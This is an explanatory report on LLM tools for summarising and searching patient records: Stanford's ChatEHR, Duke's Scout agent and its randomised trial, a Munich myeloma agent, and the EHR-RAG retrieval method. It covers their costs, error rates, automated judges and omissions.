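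These figures are illustrative. Neither Shah and colleagues nor Stanford HAI explains how often ChatEHR has to split a record, how it reconciles partial answers that disagree, or how much splitting worsens the final answer.

### Use, speed and cost

Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, on September 9, 2025. Before using it, they had to watch a training video that stressed verifying the model's answers. In roughly three months, 1,075 people completed the training, and about 100 used the tool on a given day. By July 2026, the tool had more than 3,400 active users, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*.

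Shah and colleagues report over 23,000 sessions in the first three months. Elsewhere they count 16,427 conversations containing 23,633 responses between September 9 and December 1, so the 23,000 figure is probably the number of queries.

Only about 35% of these queries were under 120,000 tokens, so nearly two thirds would have filled or overfilled a 128,000-token window. The system processed over 19 billion tokens, or roughly 800,000 per response. A few very large records may account for much of that average.

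Most answers arrived within 20 seconds, and those for larger records took up to 50. Stanford HAI had claimed response times of under a second, even for extensive histories. Assembling the data, rather than running the language model, took two thirds of the time for larger records and over 95% for complex patients. A retrieval system that fetched the record live would face much the same delay, but it could avoid some of that by preparing its embeddings in advance.

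The average query cost $0.16, and the monthly bill for language models was about $1,500. At 800,000 tokens a query, $0.16 is about 20 cents per million tokens. The strongest models cost far more. Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens, so the same query would cost about $6.40 before counting the answer. With GPT-6 Astra, it would cost about $16 as a single prompt, because OpenAI doubles its rate for long inputs, or $8 as three prompts short enough to avoid that rate. A hospital may therefore have a financial reason to split a record even when the whole record would fit in the context window.

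Follow-up questions can be much cheaper because a company can keep the processed text in a cache. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to read cached text with Claude Fable 5.2, so the input for a second question about the same 800,000 tokens would cost about $0.16. Stanford's clinicians would rarely benefit, since about 75% of sessions had only one question.

Shah and colleagues estimate that the chat tool could save $2.2 million a year in clinicians' time. They assumed that each query saves ten minutes but did not measure this.

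### Errors in the summaries

Summaries were the most common request, at about 30% of queries. Shah and colleagues checked samples of the summaries for two kinds of unsupported claim, hallucinations and inaccuracies. A hallucination is a statement with no basis in the record, such as a procedure that nobody documented. An inaccuracy contradicts the record, for example by giving a laboratory value of 5.0 when the record has 3.5.

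| | Pilot, July 2025 | After launch, September to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| All unsupported claims per summary | 2.49 | 2.33 |
| Summaries with no more than one | 44% | 50% |

The unsupported claims were unevenly spread. Half of the summaries after launch had one or none, so the other half must have averaged more than 3.6.

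Software checked each summary by cutting it and the patient's record into pieces of 500 characters, then retrieving up to 200 similar pieces of the record for each piece of the summary. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the retrieved text supported the summary. The check therefore depends on retrieval, although ChatEHR itself uses the full record, and it can count a true statement as unsupported if the search misses the evidence. Gemini also had to rate the harm each summary could cause, from none to death. Shah and colleagues do not report these ratings, so a wrong date for a routine blood test counts the same as a wrong dose in their results.

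A manual review during the pilot found that most errors involved the order of events, numerical values, or who had done something. In other errors, the model misread the overall plan of care, for example by confusing tests for a lung problem with tests for a heart problem. In many of these cases, the model probably had the right fact but attached the wrong date, number or person to it. Such errors could come from merging partial answers or from reading a very long text all at once. Shah and colleagues did not compare split records with unsplit ones.

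They also did not report whether longer records led to more errors. The appendices show how many unsupported claims each summary had but do not relate them to the length of the record. Stanford could make the comparison, because ChatEHR already logs the number of tokens in each query. This would be the most useful addition to the study, since the case for the full-record method depends on summaries staying accurate as records get longer.

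The checks covered only what the summaries stated, so leaving out the lisinopril reaction would not have lowered a summary's score. The study has no figure for omissions, which giving a model the whole record is supposed to prevent. Cahoon and colleagues' recall scores on other Stanford records suggest that omissions could be common.

User ratings are a weak substitute, as they were in Brussels, and only about 5% of users left any. Clinicians approved of 72.6% of the patient history summaries they rated, the lowest share among the five most common tasks. The approval rate was 74.2% for reviews of cancer history, 80.0% for reviews of heart history, and 95.6% for lists of obstacles to discharge, which depend more on the current stay.

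There is also no agreed standard for an acceptable error rate. Nigam Shah, who led the project, told the medical news site STAT that "nobody knows" whether Stanford's figures are good or bad. *Why some hospitals are making their own ChatGPTs for patient records* (Trang, 2026) also describes Chart Hero, a similar tool at Penn Medicine whose summaries link each fact to its source. Shah and colleagues still listed such links as a planned improvement to ChatEHR. Without them, a doctor who doubts a sentence has to search the record for the evidence, which is the work the tool was meant to save.

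### Two pilots with narrower inputs

Before launching the chat tool, Stanford tried fixed summaries that used only a selected part of the record. The first pilot summarised the history of 29 patients before their visits to an ear, nose and throat clinic. The model received one year of notes and had to cover symptoms, medications, scans and the reason for the referral. Two thirds of the summaries were usable.

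In the second pilot, ChatEHR drafted end-of-shift summaries for nurses, using the medications, measurements and other data recorded during that shift. The team had designed the prompt around an ideal note for a patient with acute chest pain. Six nurses judged the drafts for correctness, completeness, conciseness and potential harm, and only one eighth were usable.

A single shift covers far less time than a year of notes, so a long history can't explain the worse result, and a short, recent input doesn't guarantee a useful summary. Shah and colleagues concluded that the nursing drafts needed substantial changes to both the prompt and the data supplied. The type of source material may also have contributed, because a clinic note already contains a doctor's account of what happened and why, while the model has to work out which measurements in an hourly chart mattered. The two pilots were small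 and used different reviewers, so they can't show how much each factor contributed.

### How well models use long inputs

Doubts about giving a model everything go back to *Lost in the Middle*, a paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues (2023; journal version 2024). They gave language models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models did best when it was near the beginning or end of the input and worse when it was in the middle. In a patient record arranged by date, the middle covers the years between the original diagnosis and the current problem.

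The models in that paper are obsolete, and its documents were not medical. In October 2025, AlMannaa and colleagues tested whether extra notes made answers about patients worse, using four open-weight models and questions that medical experts had written or checked. They compared retrieval with giving a model all the patient's notes, only notes of the relevant type (such as discharge summaries), only notes of other types, or no notes.

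The table shows a judge model's scores, out of 100, for the correctness of free-text answers. The first set, EHRNoteQA, has 962 questions, many of which require several discharge summaries. With all notes included, its inputs averaged 9,000 tokens. The second, EHR-DS-QA, has 478 questions that each concern a single note, and its full inputs averaged 46,000 tokens.

| Model | EHRNoteQA, all notes | EHRNoteQA, relevant type | EHR-DS-QA, all notes | EHR-DS-QA, relevant type |
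|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | 72.6 | 70.7 | 59.8 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.5 | 74.4 | 62.5 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.9 | 76.0 | 57.2 | 59.1 |
| QwQ 32B | 75.5 | 82.0 | 57.7 | 61.3 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the models scored 2 to 8 points higher without the extra notes. They had the relevant notes either way, so the extra text itself must have lowered their scores. On two other sets of questions, whose full inputs averaged 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, the extra notes made little difference.

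Longer notes may also have lowered the scores. Three of the models averaged 2 to 10 points lower on questions with more than 8,000 tokens of notes than on the full sets. Those questions may have been harder in other ways, and AlMannaa and colleagues attribute one dip in the scores to faulty reference answers.

Multiple-choice scores changed less when the models were given extra notes, and three of the four models did slightly better with the full set of notes. These scores are also less reliable, because the models answered 51% to 59% of the questions correctly with no notes at all. They may have seen the records in training or inferred the answers from the options, and either would hide failures to read a long input.

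One of the study's errors shows how the full record can lead a model to a wrong answer. A question asked for a patient's final diagnoses, but the record contained discharge summaries from three admissions, each with its own list. The reference answer came from the latest summary, and the model's answer didn't match it because the earlier lists were different. Every diagnosis in those lists came from a real document, so a check for hallucinations alone would have missed the error. The latest-notes method would have avoided it by dropping the older summaries.

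The case for using the full record is stronger when the question is whether something is absent. A search returns passages that mention an operation, so it can't show that the patient never had one. AlMannaa and colleagues found several examples in which using the full record gave better answers about missing information, but they call the evidence mixed, and retrieval did better on the false-assumption questions from Akinrele and colleagues.

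All these models are much weaker than the best current models. An average ChatEHR query of 800,000 tokens would fit in the context window of GPT-6 Astra or the million-token window of Claude Fable 5.2, which LLM Reference's *Claude Fable Models by Anthropic* dates to November 9, 2026.

Whether models can use such a window well depends on the task. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as staying focused "across millions of tokens" during long tasks, in which the model can improve its work by keeping notes. Summarising a record in one pass is a different problem, closer to the LEAPS tests by Yen and colleagues, in which leading models were much better at finding stated facts than at tracking changes. The errors at Stanford fit this pattern, as inaccuracies outnumbered hallucinations by more than two to one and the order of events was a common problem. Similarly, in the antibiotics task from Myers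 and colleagues, the largest input sometimes made the dates worse.

A current model may well find the lisinopril note in a full record if a doctor asks about drug reactions. The model is less certain to mention the reaction if the doctor asks only for a summary.

### A chart summary for wards and clinics

Most hospitals won't build their own system, because companies that sell record software now include summaries. Epic, the largest such company in the United States, told STAT in January 2026 that clinicians used its patient summaries more than 16 million times a month. *Epic UGM FOMO generator SF03 tale of 2 environments* (Lin, 2026) gives a rare account of how one health system judged them. CT Lin, a physician who formerly led medical informatics at UCHealth in Colorado, took notes on a talk about a pilot at Hartford in Connecticut, which tested the summaries on hospital wards and in outpatient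 clinics.

The ward teams were delighted with the tool because it drafted an account of the patient's hospital course, which was exactly what they wanted. Use dropped quickly in the clinics, where clinicians found the summaries incomplete and less relevant, though not wrong. Hartford decided against a broad launch in its clinics and shelved the tool for later review. Epic is planning major changes to the outpatient version.

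Lin records two specific complaints. The first was that a summary was misleading. The pilot version relied mainly on notes, and for one patient it reported weight loss but had no access to a radiology study that showed a lung mass. Weight loss has many possible causes, but together with a lung mass it suggests cancer. The second complaint was about length. One patient's summary, arranged by medical problem, had 21 problems to cover, and the first six paragraphs were already too much to read.

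Lin's notes are brief and contain no usage figures, so they are weak evidence of how common these problems were. The difference between the two settings is still plausible, because a hospital stay has a clear beginning, a main problem and daily notes that restate it. An outpatient's history can span decades and several hospitals, and the doctor may want only what is relevant to today's visit.

The lung mass example also applies to full-record systems that let users choose the data. A ChatEHR user who leaves out diagnostic reports could get the same misleading summary, however large the model's context window is. Including everything would prevent this, but could make it harder for the model to select which of the 21 problems the doctor needs to know about.

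## Duke's Scout: an AI agent that searches the record, tested in a randomised trial

A system can let the model choose what to read, instead of searching once or sending the whole record. Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, built an assistant called Scout that searches a patient's record in several steps and links the claims in its answers to their sources. Scout is one of the few tools of this kind to have had a randomised trial. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026) compared how clinicians worked with Scout and with the record alone.

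### How Scout answers a question

Scout is an AI agent, meaning that a language model chooses an action, reads the result and decides what to do next. One model, the orchestrator, plans each task and calls on subagents, which are models that each handle one type of data, such as notes, laboratory values or medications. All the models are from OpenAI's GPT family and run on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

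Gao and colleagues give the example of a question about how a drug affected a patient's laboratory values. In the invented heparin case, a doctor might ask what heparin did to the patient's platelets, and Scout could answer in five steps.

1. The orchestrator reads the question and plans to find the dates of the heparin treatment first.
2. The medication subagent finds that heparin started on day 2 and stopped on day 8.
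3. The orchestrator passes those dates to the laboratory subagent, which filters the results and returns a fall in platelets from 210 to 84.
4. The note subagent looks for passages that explain the fall.
5. The model writes the answer. Each piece of data has kept the identifier of its original entry, so the user can click on a citation and see the source passage on an "evidence card".

A single search would have trouble finding the platelet counts because the table of blood results does not mention heparin, and the dates that make the table relevant are in a different entry. An agent that has found those dates can use them to search for the counts. Searching again also gives the system another chance to find each event in a sequence, and missing one can be enough to spoil a summary.

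The agent's search plan can cause an omission. The test that ruled out HIT, the immune reaction to heparin, came back on day 12. An agent that searched only days 2 to 8 would report probable HIT, cite a genuine note for it, and miss the correction. To find the correction, it would also have to search for later evidence against the diagnosis.

Scout answers simple questions faster by using only the note subagent. Users can restrict the search by date, encounter or type of note. Like the Brussels assistant, Scout has access to the structured allergy list.

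### The crossover trial

The trial covered seven specialties: nephrology, transplant surgery, oncology, adult cardiology, paediatric cardiology, emergency medicine and psychiatry. A senior physician in each wrote a task based on real work, with a template to fill in, and chose ten patients whose charts they knew. Filling in the psychiatry template meant listing all the psychiatric drugs a patient had tried, with dates, doses, side effects and the reason for stopping each one, which could require searching years of notes. The emergency medicine template covered a single visit.

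Twenty clinicians and other staff each completed ten cases, making 200 in total. Half the participants in each specialty were assigned to use Scout for the first five cases and only the record for the other five, and the rest were assigned the reverse. Because each person works under both conditions in this crossover design, a few unusually fast readers cannot create a false difference between the two conditions.

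Participants timed themselves with a stopwatch and stopped when they felt comfortable submitting the result for review. The times with Scout include writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them, either on the evidence cards or in the record. The physician who had written the task then scored the results from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and relevance. The researchers removed names, put everything in the same format and shuffled the order to hide which results came from Scout.

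| Measure | Record alone | With Scout | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case, minutes | 9.67 | 6.03 | 37.6% less (31.1% to 43.5%) |
| Completeness, 0–10 | 7.39 | 8.23 | +0.84 (0.44 to 1.24) |
| Accuracy, 0–10 | 8.08 | 8.28 | +0.20 (−0.20 to 0.61) |
| Relevance, 0–10 | 8.50 | 8.55 | +0.05 (−0.33 to 0.43) |
| Workload, 0–100, lower is better | 32.8 | 24.1 | −8.7 (−12.0 to −5.5) |

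The times are geometric means, which give less weight to a few very slow cases. For two cases of 4 and 16 minutes, the geometric mean is √(4 × 16), or 8 minutes, while the ordinary mean is 10.

The researchers had decided in advance that Scout would count as "non-inferior" on a quality score if the lower end of the confidence interval stayed above −0.5. Scout met this criterion on all three scores. The interval for completeness is also entirely above zero, which suggests a real improvement, although the researchers had not planned to test for one.

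On average, participants scored a little above 7 for completeness without Scout and a little above 8 with it. In the scoring guide, a 7 means that one moderately important item is missing or lacks detail, and an 8 means that one or two secondary items are missing or thin. People who search a record by hand also leave things out, and studies that compare a model only with an ideal list of facts cannot measure how often they do.

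Participants reported much less effort and mental demand with Scout, but rated their own performance 4.8 points worse on a 100-point scale. Gao and colleagues suggest that finding the facts by hand makes people more familiar with the material and therefore more confident. Because participants on average rated their performance lower when their work was more complete, their confidence would have been a poor way to detect omissions.

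### What the trial can credit to Scout

The trial is good evidence that clinicians can fill in such templates faster and with fewer gaps when they use Scout. Participants checked the output and could correct it, so the trial measured how well they worked with the tool. A busy doctor who receives a summary directly may check it much less carefully.

The scorers were well placed to notice missing facts because they knew the patients, but they had also chosen the cases and decided what belonged in each answer. The completeness score covers only the items in the template, and the expert questions that Saba and colleagues proposed have the same weakness. Only one physician scored each specialty, and five of the seven specialties had two participants each, so the results for individual specialties are weak evidence.

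No group in the trial used plain RAG or a model given the full record. Either might have saved as much time by giving the clinician a draft to check, so the trial does not show that repeated search caused the gain. Gao and colleagues also write that errors of omission need more study.

Other research on such tools also leaves these questions open. TechTarget reports on a study in which an AI agent wrote discharge summaries. Omissions were frequent, 20% of the summaries had inaccuracies and 2% had hallucinations, though physicians judged that 88% had no potential for harm. The agent left out information such as plans for stable long-term conditions and doubts about the diagnosis. According to the study, reviewers could identify these omissions, but a doctor who has never met the patient would find them harder to spot.

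A randomised trial at UNC tests Evidently, a tool that summarises patient records. Outpatient specialists receive it either immediately or after eight weeks, according to Veeva's *AI tool to reduce clinician documentation burden*. The trial evaluates their workload, efficiency and experience, so it also tests people using a tool. Nothing in the trial's description suggests that Evidently is an agent.

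### What a citation can and cannot catch

Citations make a claim much easier to check, as long as the system had evidence when it wrote the answer. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a rare fault that Scout's developers found in May 2026. A subagent could fail after it began returning evidence, leaving the model with none when it wrote the answer. The developers moved the evidence check to just before the model writes the answer and added two tests that run before every new release.

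A model can also cite the right passage and misuse it. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge summary task before its clinical use found that Scout sometimes misread doses described in prose and added them up incorrectly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers familiar with how clinicians write such notes could spot the mistake. The developers now instruct the model to copy medication details word for word and not to calculate doses.

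Moll and colleagues tested an agent on myeloma records in Munich and checked its citations for 48 answers that matched the experts' and 48 that did not. The cited documents fully supported all of the matching answers, but also 26 of the others. Some of those 26 were probably defensible, since a senior haematologist who reviewed every mismatch found that many came from ambiguous records or mistakes in the reference answers. Even so, a doctor who finds the expected sentence in a cited document cannot conclude that the answer is right, because a later document may contradict it.

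Citations don't help readers catch omissions, because a missing fact has no citation to click. Omissions were the main failing in the Stanford test by Cahoon and colleagues. They checked the answers to 50 of the questions and found that the record supported 99.2% of the facts the models stated.

### When the automated judge is wrong

Gao and colleagues also had GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, check Scout's outputs for the 70 patient cases. The software split each output into claims, and GPT-4.1 judged whether the cited passages supported them. If they did not, it checked the full text of the relevant documents. It flagged 27 hallucinations and 24 inaccuracies, or 0.73 errors per output, and found no errors in 47 of the outputs. This rate is well below ChatEHR's 2.33 errors per summary, but the two studies used different judges, methods and tasks.

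People then checked all 187 claims from five of the patients. They confirmed the 170 claims the judge had accepted. Of the 17 it had flagged, 11 were supported by the record, two were true but lacked the right citation, and four were errors.

The judge had sometimes missed evidence that Scout had cited correctly, or marked a fair paraphrase as a mistake. It also flagged omissions that were irrelevant to the question. In one explanation, it listed a patient's gum disease among the facts it could not verify, then cited the problem list as confirming the disease.

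These five patients made up only 7% of the cases but accounted for a third of all the flags, so they were not typical, and the share of false alarms among the other flags may not be two thirds as well. The review still shows that a judge's raw count can be far higher than the number of real errors. Some of the errors counted in the Stanford study may also be false alarms, because Duke took its judging prompts from that study.

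Scout's real errors were mainly of two types. In one, it repeated outdated information that more recent notes contradicted, just as a summary might still report HIT after a test had ruled it out. In the other, it put symptoms in the wrong category. There were too few errors to tell how common either type is, but searching in several steps did not prevent errors from outdated information.

Automated judges have spread quickly. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies, 36 of them from 2025 or 2026. But a judge can detect omissions only if it has a separate list of what the summary should contain.

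Cahoon and colleagues used such lists and compared their judge with two human annotators on 50 answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each accept 90% of claims would agree 82% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 91% of the time, kappa is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5.

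| What the rater had to decide | Judge and each annotator | The two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Is a fact in the answer also in the reference? | 0.79 and 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Is a fact in the reference also in the answer? | 0.51 and 0.60 | 0.61 |

The second question detects omissions, and both the judge and the people answered it less consistently. An answer may mention a drug without its dose or a disease without its stage, and reasonable people disagree about whether that counts. Small differences in recall between two systems therefore deserve caution, even when a judge has scored thousands of facts.

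### Agents compared with simpler methods

In the Munich study, Moll and colleagues used five open-weight models to make the comparison missing from Duke's trial. The table shows how often each method's answers matched the experts'.

| Model | Single search | Repeated search | Full record | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.5% | 75.4% | 75.8% | 79.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 64.9% | 68.2% | 72.0% | 77.9% |
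| Qwen3-Next-80B | 75.0% | 76.5% | 76.1% | 76.8% |
| Gemma 4-31B | 74.7% | 82.4% | 81.3% | 81.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.9% | 72.1% | 68.4% | 77.4% |

The agent helped three of the models considerably but made almost no difference to Qwen and Gemma, the two that did best with the full record or a repeated search. A hospital using a strong current model may therefore gain less than the main result suggests.

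With gpt-oss-120b, the agent beat the full record by only about one point on questions that a single document could answer, but by 9.4 points on the hardest questions, which required applying medical criteria to evidence from several dates. For the ten patients with the longest records, it led by 13.5 points, though the margin of error is wide for such a small group.

Most of this advantage came from the agent's 41 sets of written instructions, which the researchers call skills, rather than from its searching. Some explain how to work out whether a patient is eligible for a treatment. Others give rules for conflicting notes, for example that the most recent document takes precedence and that a treatment actually given overrides one that was only planned. Without the skills, the agent's score fell from 79.6% to 76.6%, less than a point above the full record's score. On the hardest questions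 it fell from 65.1% to 53.3%, below the full record's 55.7%. Removing any other single component, such as the advance plan or the date filters, lowered the score by at most 0.4 points.

The model that read the full record did not have the skills, and it might have improved as much with them. The rule about recent documents is a plausible remedy for outdated diagnoses in any system, but it would fail if the most recent document was a copy of an old one.

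The agent's remaining errors were about as frequent as disagreements between the experts, but they were more likely to change a patient's treatment. Moll and colleagues classed 33 of the agent's 57 errors as clinically significant, compared with 12 of the 64 disagreements between experts.

An agent did worse in the Stanford test by Cahoon and colleagues, where it found fewer of the required facts than the latest-notes method, by 8 percentage points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4 points with Claude Haiku 4.5. It did not beat a single embedding search either. Its recall fell by 20 points when a question needed facts from several encounters, compared with 13 for the embedding search, although an agent should have its greatest advantage on such questions.

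Its search tool may be part of the reason. It matched exact keywords and returned the newest notes first, showing only the first 100 characters of each. A search for "allergy" would miss the telephone note about lisinopril, and a search for "lisinopril" would list it below every later note that mentioned the drug. The agent could take up to 300 turns, but with Opus it stopped after about four on average.

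The Munich agent also searched notes by keyword, so keyword search alone cannot explain the difference. But it ranked the results by relevance, widened the search automatically when it found nothing, and had instructions written for the kinds of question in the test. The Stanford agent had to answer whatever a doctor might ask when admitting a patient, which is closer to writing a general summary.

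*Synthetic Hospital* isolates the effect of letting an agent choose what to read by comparing an agent that receives the relevant chart at the start with one that has to search for its evidence. Both work in several steps, so working in steps cannot explain a difference between them. With all three models tested, the searching agent scored 0.10 to 0.18 higher on diagnosis, which required combining evidence from many encounters. The patients were artificial, but this is the clearest evidence that selective reading can itself help.

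### Tokens, delay and a two-year limit

Agents usually use more tokens than a single search. In *AgenticRAG* (2026), a study of company documents and other non-medical text, an agent used 52,300 tokens per query on one test, while a single search used 20,400. On long financial filings, the agent used 114,800 tokens, 7.8 times as many as a single search.

Part of the reason is that an agent may resend what it has already read each time it calls the model. If each of n calls adds a tokens to the prompt, the total input is:

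a + 2a + … + na = a · n(n + 1) / 2

If each of five calls adds 20,000 tokens and resends all the earlier ones, the total is 300,000 tokens, although only 100,000 are new. Caching makes the repeated text cheaper, and a system can also compress or discard old results.

Yeh and colleagues analysed 80,465 tasks that 2,635 users ran on Scout at Duke between September 2025 and August 2026. Of these tasks, 40.4% asked for a summary or synthesis. Although Scout searches the record selectively, it used about 1.2 million tokens per task on average, more than ChatEHR's roughly 800,000 per response. Very large tasks raised Scout's average, and the median was 630,000 tokens for the most intensive fifth of users and 390,000 for the rest.

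Half of Scout's responses took more than 39.9 seconds, and one in ten took more than 153 seconds. In Munich, where all the methods ran on the same hardware, the median response time was 20.9 seconds for the agent, 5.0 for the full record and 2.3 for a single search. A doctor can tolerate such delays more easily when preparing for a clinic than during an emergency.

Model charges for Scout averaged about $1.70 per task over the whole period. The median fell from $1.35 in February 2026 to 27 cents in early August and 9 cents in the 30 days to September 23.

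The developers saved money partly by discouraging searches of the whole record. Tasks that searched the whole record had a median cost of $1.51, compared with 13 cents for tasks limited to the past 30 days. In May 2026, 31.7% of tasks used the "all-time" option. By July the developers had replaced that option with a two-year window, although users can still search a patient's whole history by entering the dates themselves.

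If a doctor accepts the two-year window, Scout will not find the nine-year-old telephone note about lisinopril, however well it searches. Yeh and colleagues regard an unnecessarily wide window as a waste of money, which is fair when a doctor is asking about this week's blood tests but less convincing when the doctor wants a summary of a new patient's history. The models Scout uses have become more than 70% cheaper since it was first deployed, which would cut the cost of a typical whole-history task to about 45 cents.

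## EHR-RAG: retrieval by event and date, repeated until the evidence suffices

When an agent such as Scout plans its own searches, its costs and delays are hard to predict. A system can instead search repeatedly in a fixed order of steps, with the model mainly writing the queries. Cao, Chen and Guo (2026) describe such a system in *EHR-RAG*, for structured records spanning many years. They tested it on clinical predictions, such as whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, not on summaries.

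EHR-RAG is meant to solve three problems. A long record exceeds the context window, and keeping only the latest events drops the earlier ones. Relevant events are scattered over years, and a search that returns isolated entries loses their order. A single search also often misses evidence that is only indirectly related to the query.

### A record made of events

The records came from *EHRSHOT* (Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023), a public collection of records from 6,739 Stanford patients. The average record has 6,174 events, such as diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results, and the longest has 199,913. Wornow and colleagues removed all clinical notes, so a reaction recorded only in a telephone note would be missing.

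EHR-RAG turns each event into a line of text, for example "[2018-02-05 08:56:00] measurement - Blood Pressure (value: 120 mmHg)". At roughly 30 tokens a line, the average record would take about 185,000 tokens and the longest about 6 million. Cao and colleagues capped the input at 128,000 tokens.

### Searching by event type and date

Embeddings represent meaning well but are poor at telling a high number from a low one. EHR-RAG therefore handles numeric results separately.

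1. The software groups the results by name, so that all platelet counts form one series.
2. It compares the names with the query and keeps the 30 most similar series.
3. The language model picks the 10 most useful of these.
4. The software keeps the five latest values in each.

It cuts the other events into chunks of 100 lines, with an overlap of five. A search finds the 100 chunks most similar to the query, and the software ranks them again by a score that includes their date:

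score(c) = 0.75 · similarity(q, c) + 0.25 · time(c)

time(c) = max( exp(−d / 180), exp(−e / 3,650) )

Here d is the number of days from the chunk to the prediction, and e is the number of days from the first event in the record to the chunk. The first term gives more weight to recent events and falls to 0.37 after 180 days. The second gives more weight to events near the start of the record, when a disease may have begun, and falls to the same value after ten years. The model receives the five highest-scoring chunks in date order.

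Suppose the record did include the nine-year-old note about lisinopril. The note's time score would be 0.90 if the patient's record began ten years ago but 0.33 if it began 20 years ago, although the reaction is just as dangerous in both cases. In a 20-year record, events from about 11 months ago get the lowest time score, though a summary may well need them.

The first event may also be earlier than the formula's designers intended. EHRSHOT's timelines last from 19 to 88 years, which matches the patients' ages, although Stanford's data begin in 1990. Each timeline therefore probably starts with a date of birth. If EHR-RAG counts from there, an event at age 50 gets an early-history score of 0.007. Cao and colleagues do not mention excluding birth dates.

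### Adding queries until the evidence suffices

Each task has a fixed opening query, such as "clinical factors and events associated with prolonged hospital stay". After each search, the model reads the evidence so far and either replies "ENOUGH" or writes another query:

qₜ₊₁ = M(qₜ, Eₜ)

Eₜ₊₁ = Merge(Eₜ, Retrieve(qₜ₊₁))

M is the language model, qₜ is the query in round t, and Eₜ is the evidence collected by then. Merging removes duplicate chunks and sorts the rest by date. The process stops after three rounds even if the model requests more evidence.

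A new query can have at most 15 words, must cover a single clinical aspect, and must differ from the earlier ones. It also can't contain dates, so EHR-RAG can't search between the dates of a treatment, whereas Scout can.

### Evidence for and against

EHR-RAG runs the whole search twice for each prediction, once for evidence that the outcome will happen and once for evidence that it will not. The model writes an argument for each side, using only the evidence that supports it. EHR-RAG then gives the model both arguments, both sets of chunks and the numeric results in a final prompt, with instructions to compare the strength of the two sides and to predict that the outcome will not happen if they are about equal.

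Cao and colleagues give the example of a 56-year-old woman who had just had a planned operation on a brain aneurysm. The task was to predict whether she would stay in hospital for at least seven days. The first series of searches looked for complications such as fluid on the brain, and the second for signs that she was ready to leave, such as walking independently. EHR-RAG correctly predicted a short stay, and she went home the next day. The same model predicted a long stay when it was given the latest events or the results of a single search, putting too much weight on the risky operation and her other illnesses.

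### Comparison with simpler methods

Cao and colleagues compared EHR-RAG with five other methods, using GPT-5, on four prediction tasks: long stays, readmission within 30 days, a new diagnosis of heart attack within a year, and the severity of the patient's anaemia at the next blood test. The table shows macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each possible answer, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one.

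| Text given to GPT-5 | Long stay | Readmission | Heart attack | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 1,000 events | 66.5 | 44.4 | 58.0 | 28.4 |
| 1,000 events of the most frequent kinds | 56.6 | 44.1 | 52.1 | 26.2 |
| Random chunks | 61.5 | 49.6 | 47.2 | 32.4 |
| Single search, 10 chunks | 64.8 | 43.4 | 59.8 | 20.4 |
| Repeated search, up to 15 chunks | 60.9 | 45.2 | 56.5 | 31.6 |
| EHR-RAG | 70.2 | 60.9 | 76.3 | 44.1 |

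EHR-RAG scored highest on every task, beating the strongest alternative by an average of 10.8 points. Selecting records with a single search did worse than taking the latest events on three tasks and worse than taking random chunks on two. Repeating the search without EHR-RAG's other parts did not consistently improve results.

The comparison favoured EHR-RAG, partly because its final prompt contained advice that the other methods' prompt lacked. For readmission, the advice was that the outcome is uncommon and should be predicted only on strong evidence. For heart attacks, it was to lean towards "yes", and for anaemia, to prefer the middle categories when uncertain. Only the long-stay task had no such advice, and there EHR-RAG gained just 3.6 points.

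EHR-RAG could also use more text. Its two series of three searches, with five chunks per search, can return 3,000 events, while most of the other methods received about 1,000, although Cao and colleagues describe the budgets as equal. At the estimated 30 tokens a line, 1,000 events fill only about a quarter of the 128,000-token cap, so the latest-events method could have used several times as many.

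The heart attack scores suggest that advice alone does not explain the gains. The scores are consistent with a test set of 241 cases in which the single search correctly predicted 4 heart attacks and EHR-RAG predicted 11, with the same number of false alarms. Advice to lean towards "yes" would normally have increased the false alarms too. Still, the 16-point gain in the table represents just seven more correctly predicted heart attacks.

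Cao and colleagues also report long-stay results for Claude Opus 4.5 and Llama 3.1-8B, but every figure is identical for the two models. At least one set must be a mistake, so these results are evidence of a gain with at most one model besides GPT-5.

### What each part adds

The researchers removed one part of EHR-RAG at a time and repeated two of the tasks. The table again shows macro-F1.

| Version | Long stay | Anaemia |
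|---|---|---|
| EHR-RAG | 70.2 | 44.1 |
| Without retrieval by event type and date | 68.5 | 40.1 |
| Without repeated queries | 68.2 | 41.4 |
| Without evidence for and against | 67.6 | 38.6 |
| Single search | 64.8 | 20.4 |

The accuracy figures are consistent with 255 test cases for long stays and 442 for anaemia. For long stays, the system got 3 fewer answers right without retrieval by type and date, 5 fewer without the repeated queries, and 9 fewer without the two-sided search. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

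For anaemia, the same changes reduced the number of correct answers by 16, 13 and 45. Retrieval by type and date may help because it supplies the latest blood results, which probably predict the next result well. The two-sided search seems to help most, but removing it also halves the number of searches and may remove the prompt with the advice about middle categories. Cao and colleagues didn't test the advice separately.

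### From predictions to summaries

A prediction can be right even if the model has seen very little of the patient's history. Missing a reaction to lisinopril would rarely change a readmission forecast, but leaving it out of a summary would be a serious error. EHR-RAG's scores are therefore not evidence that it finds everything a summary needs.

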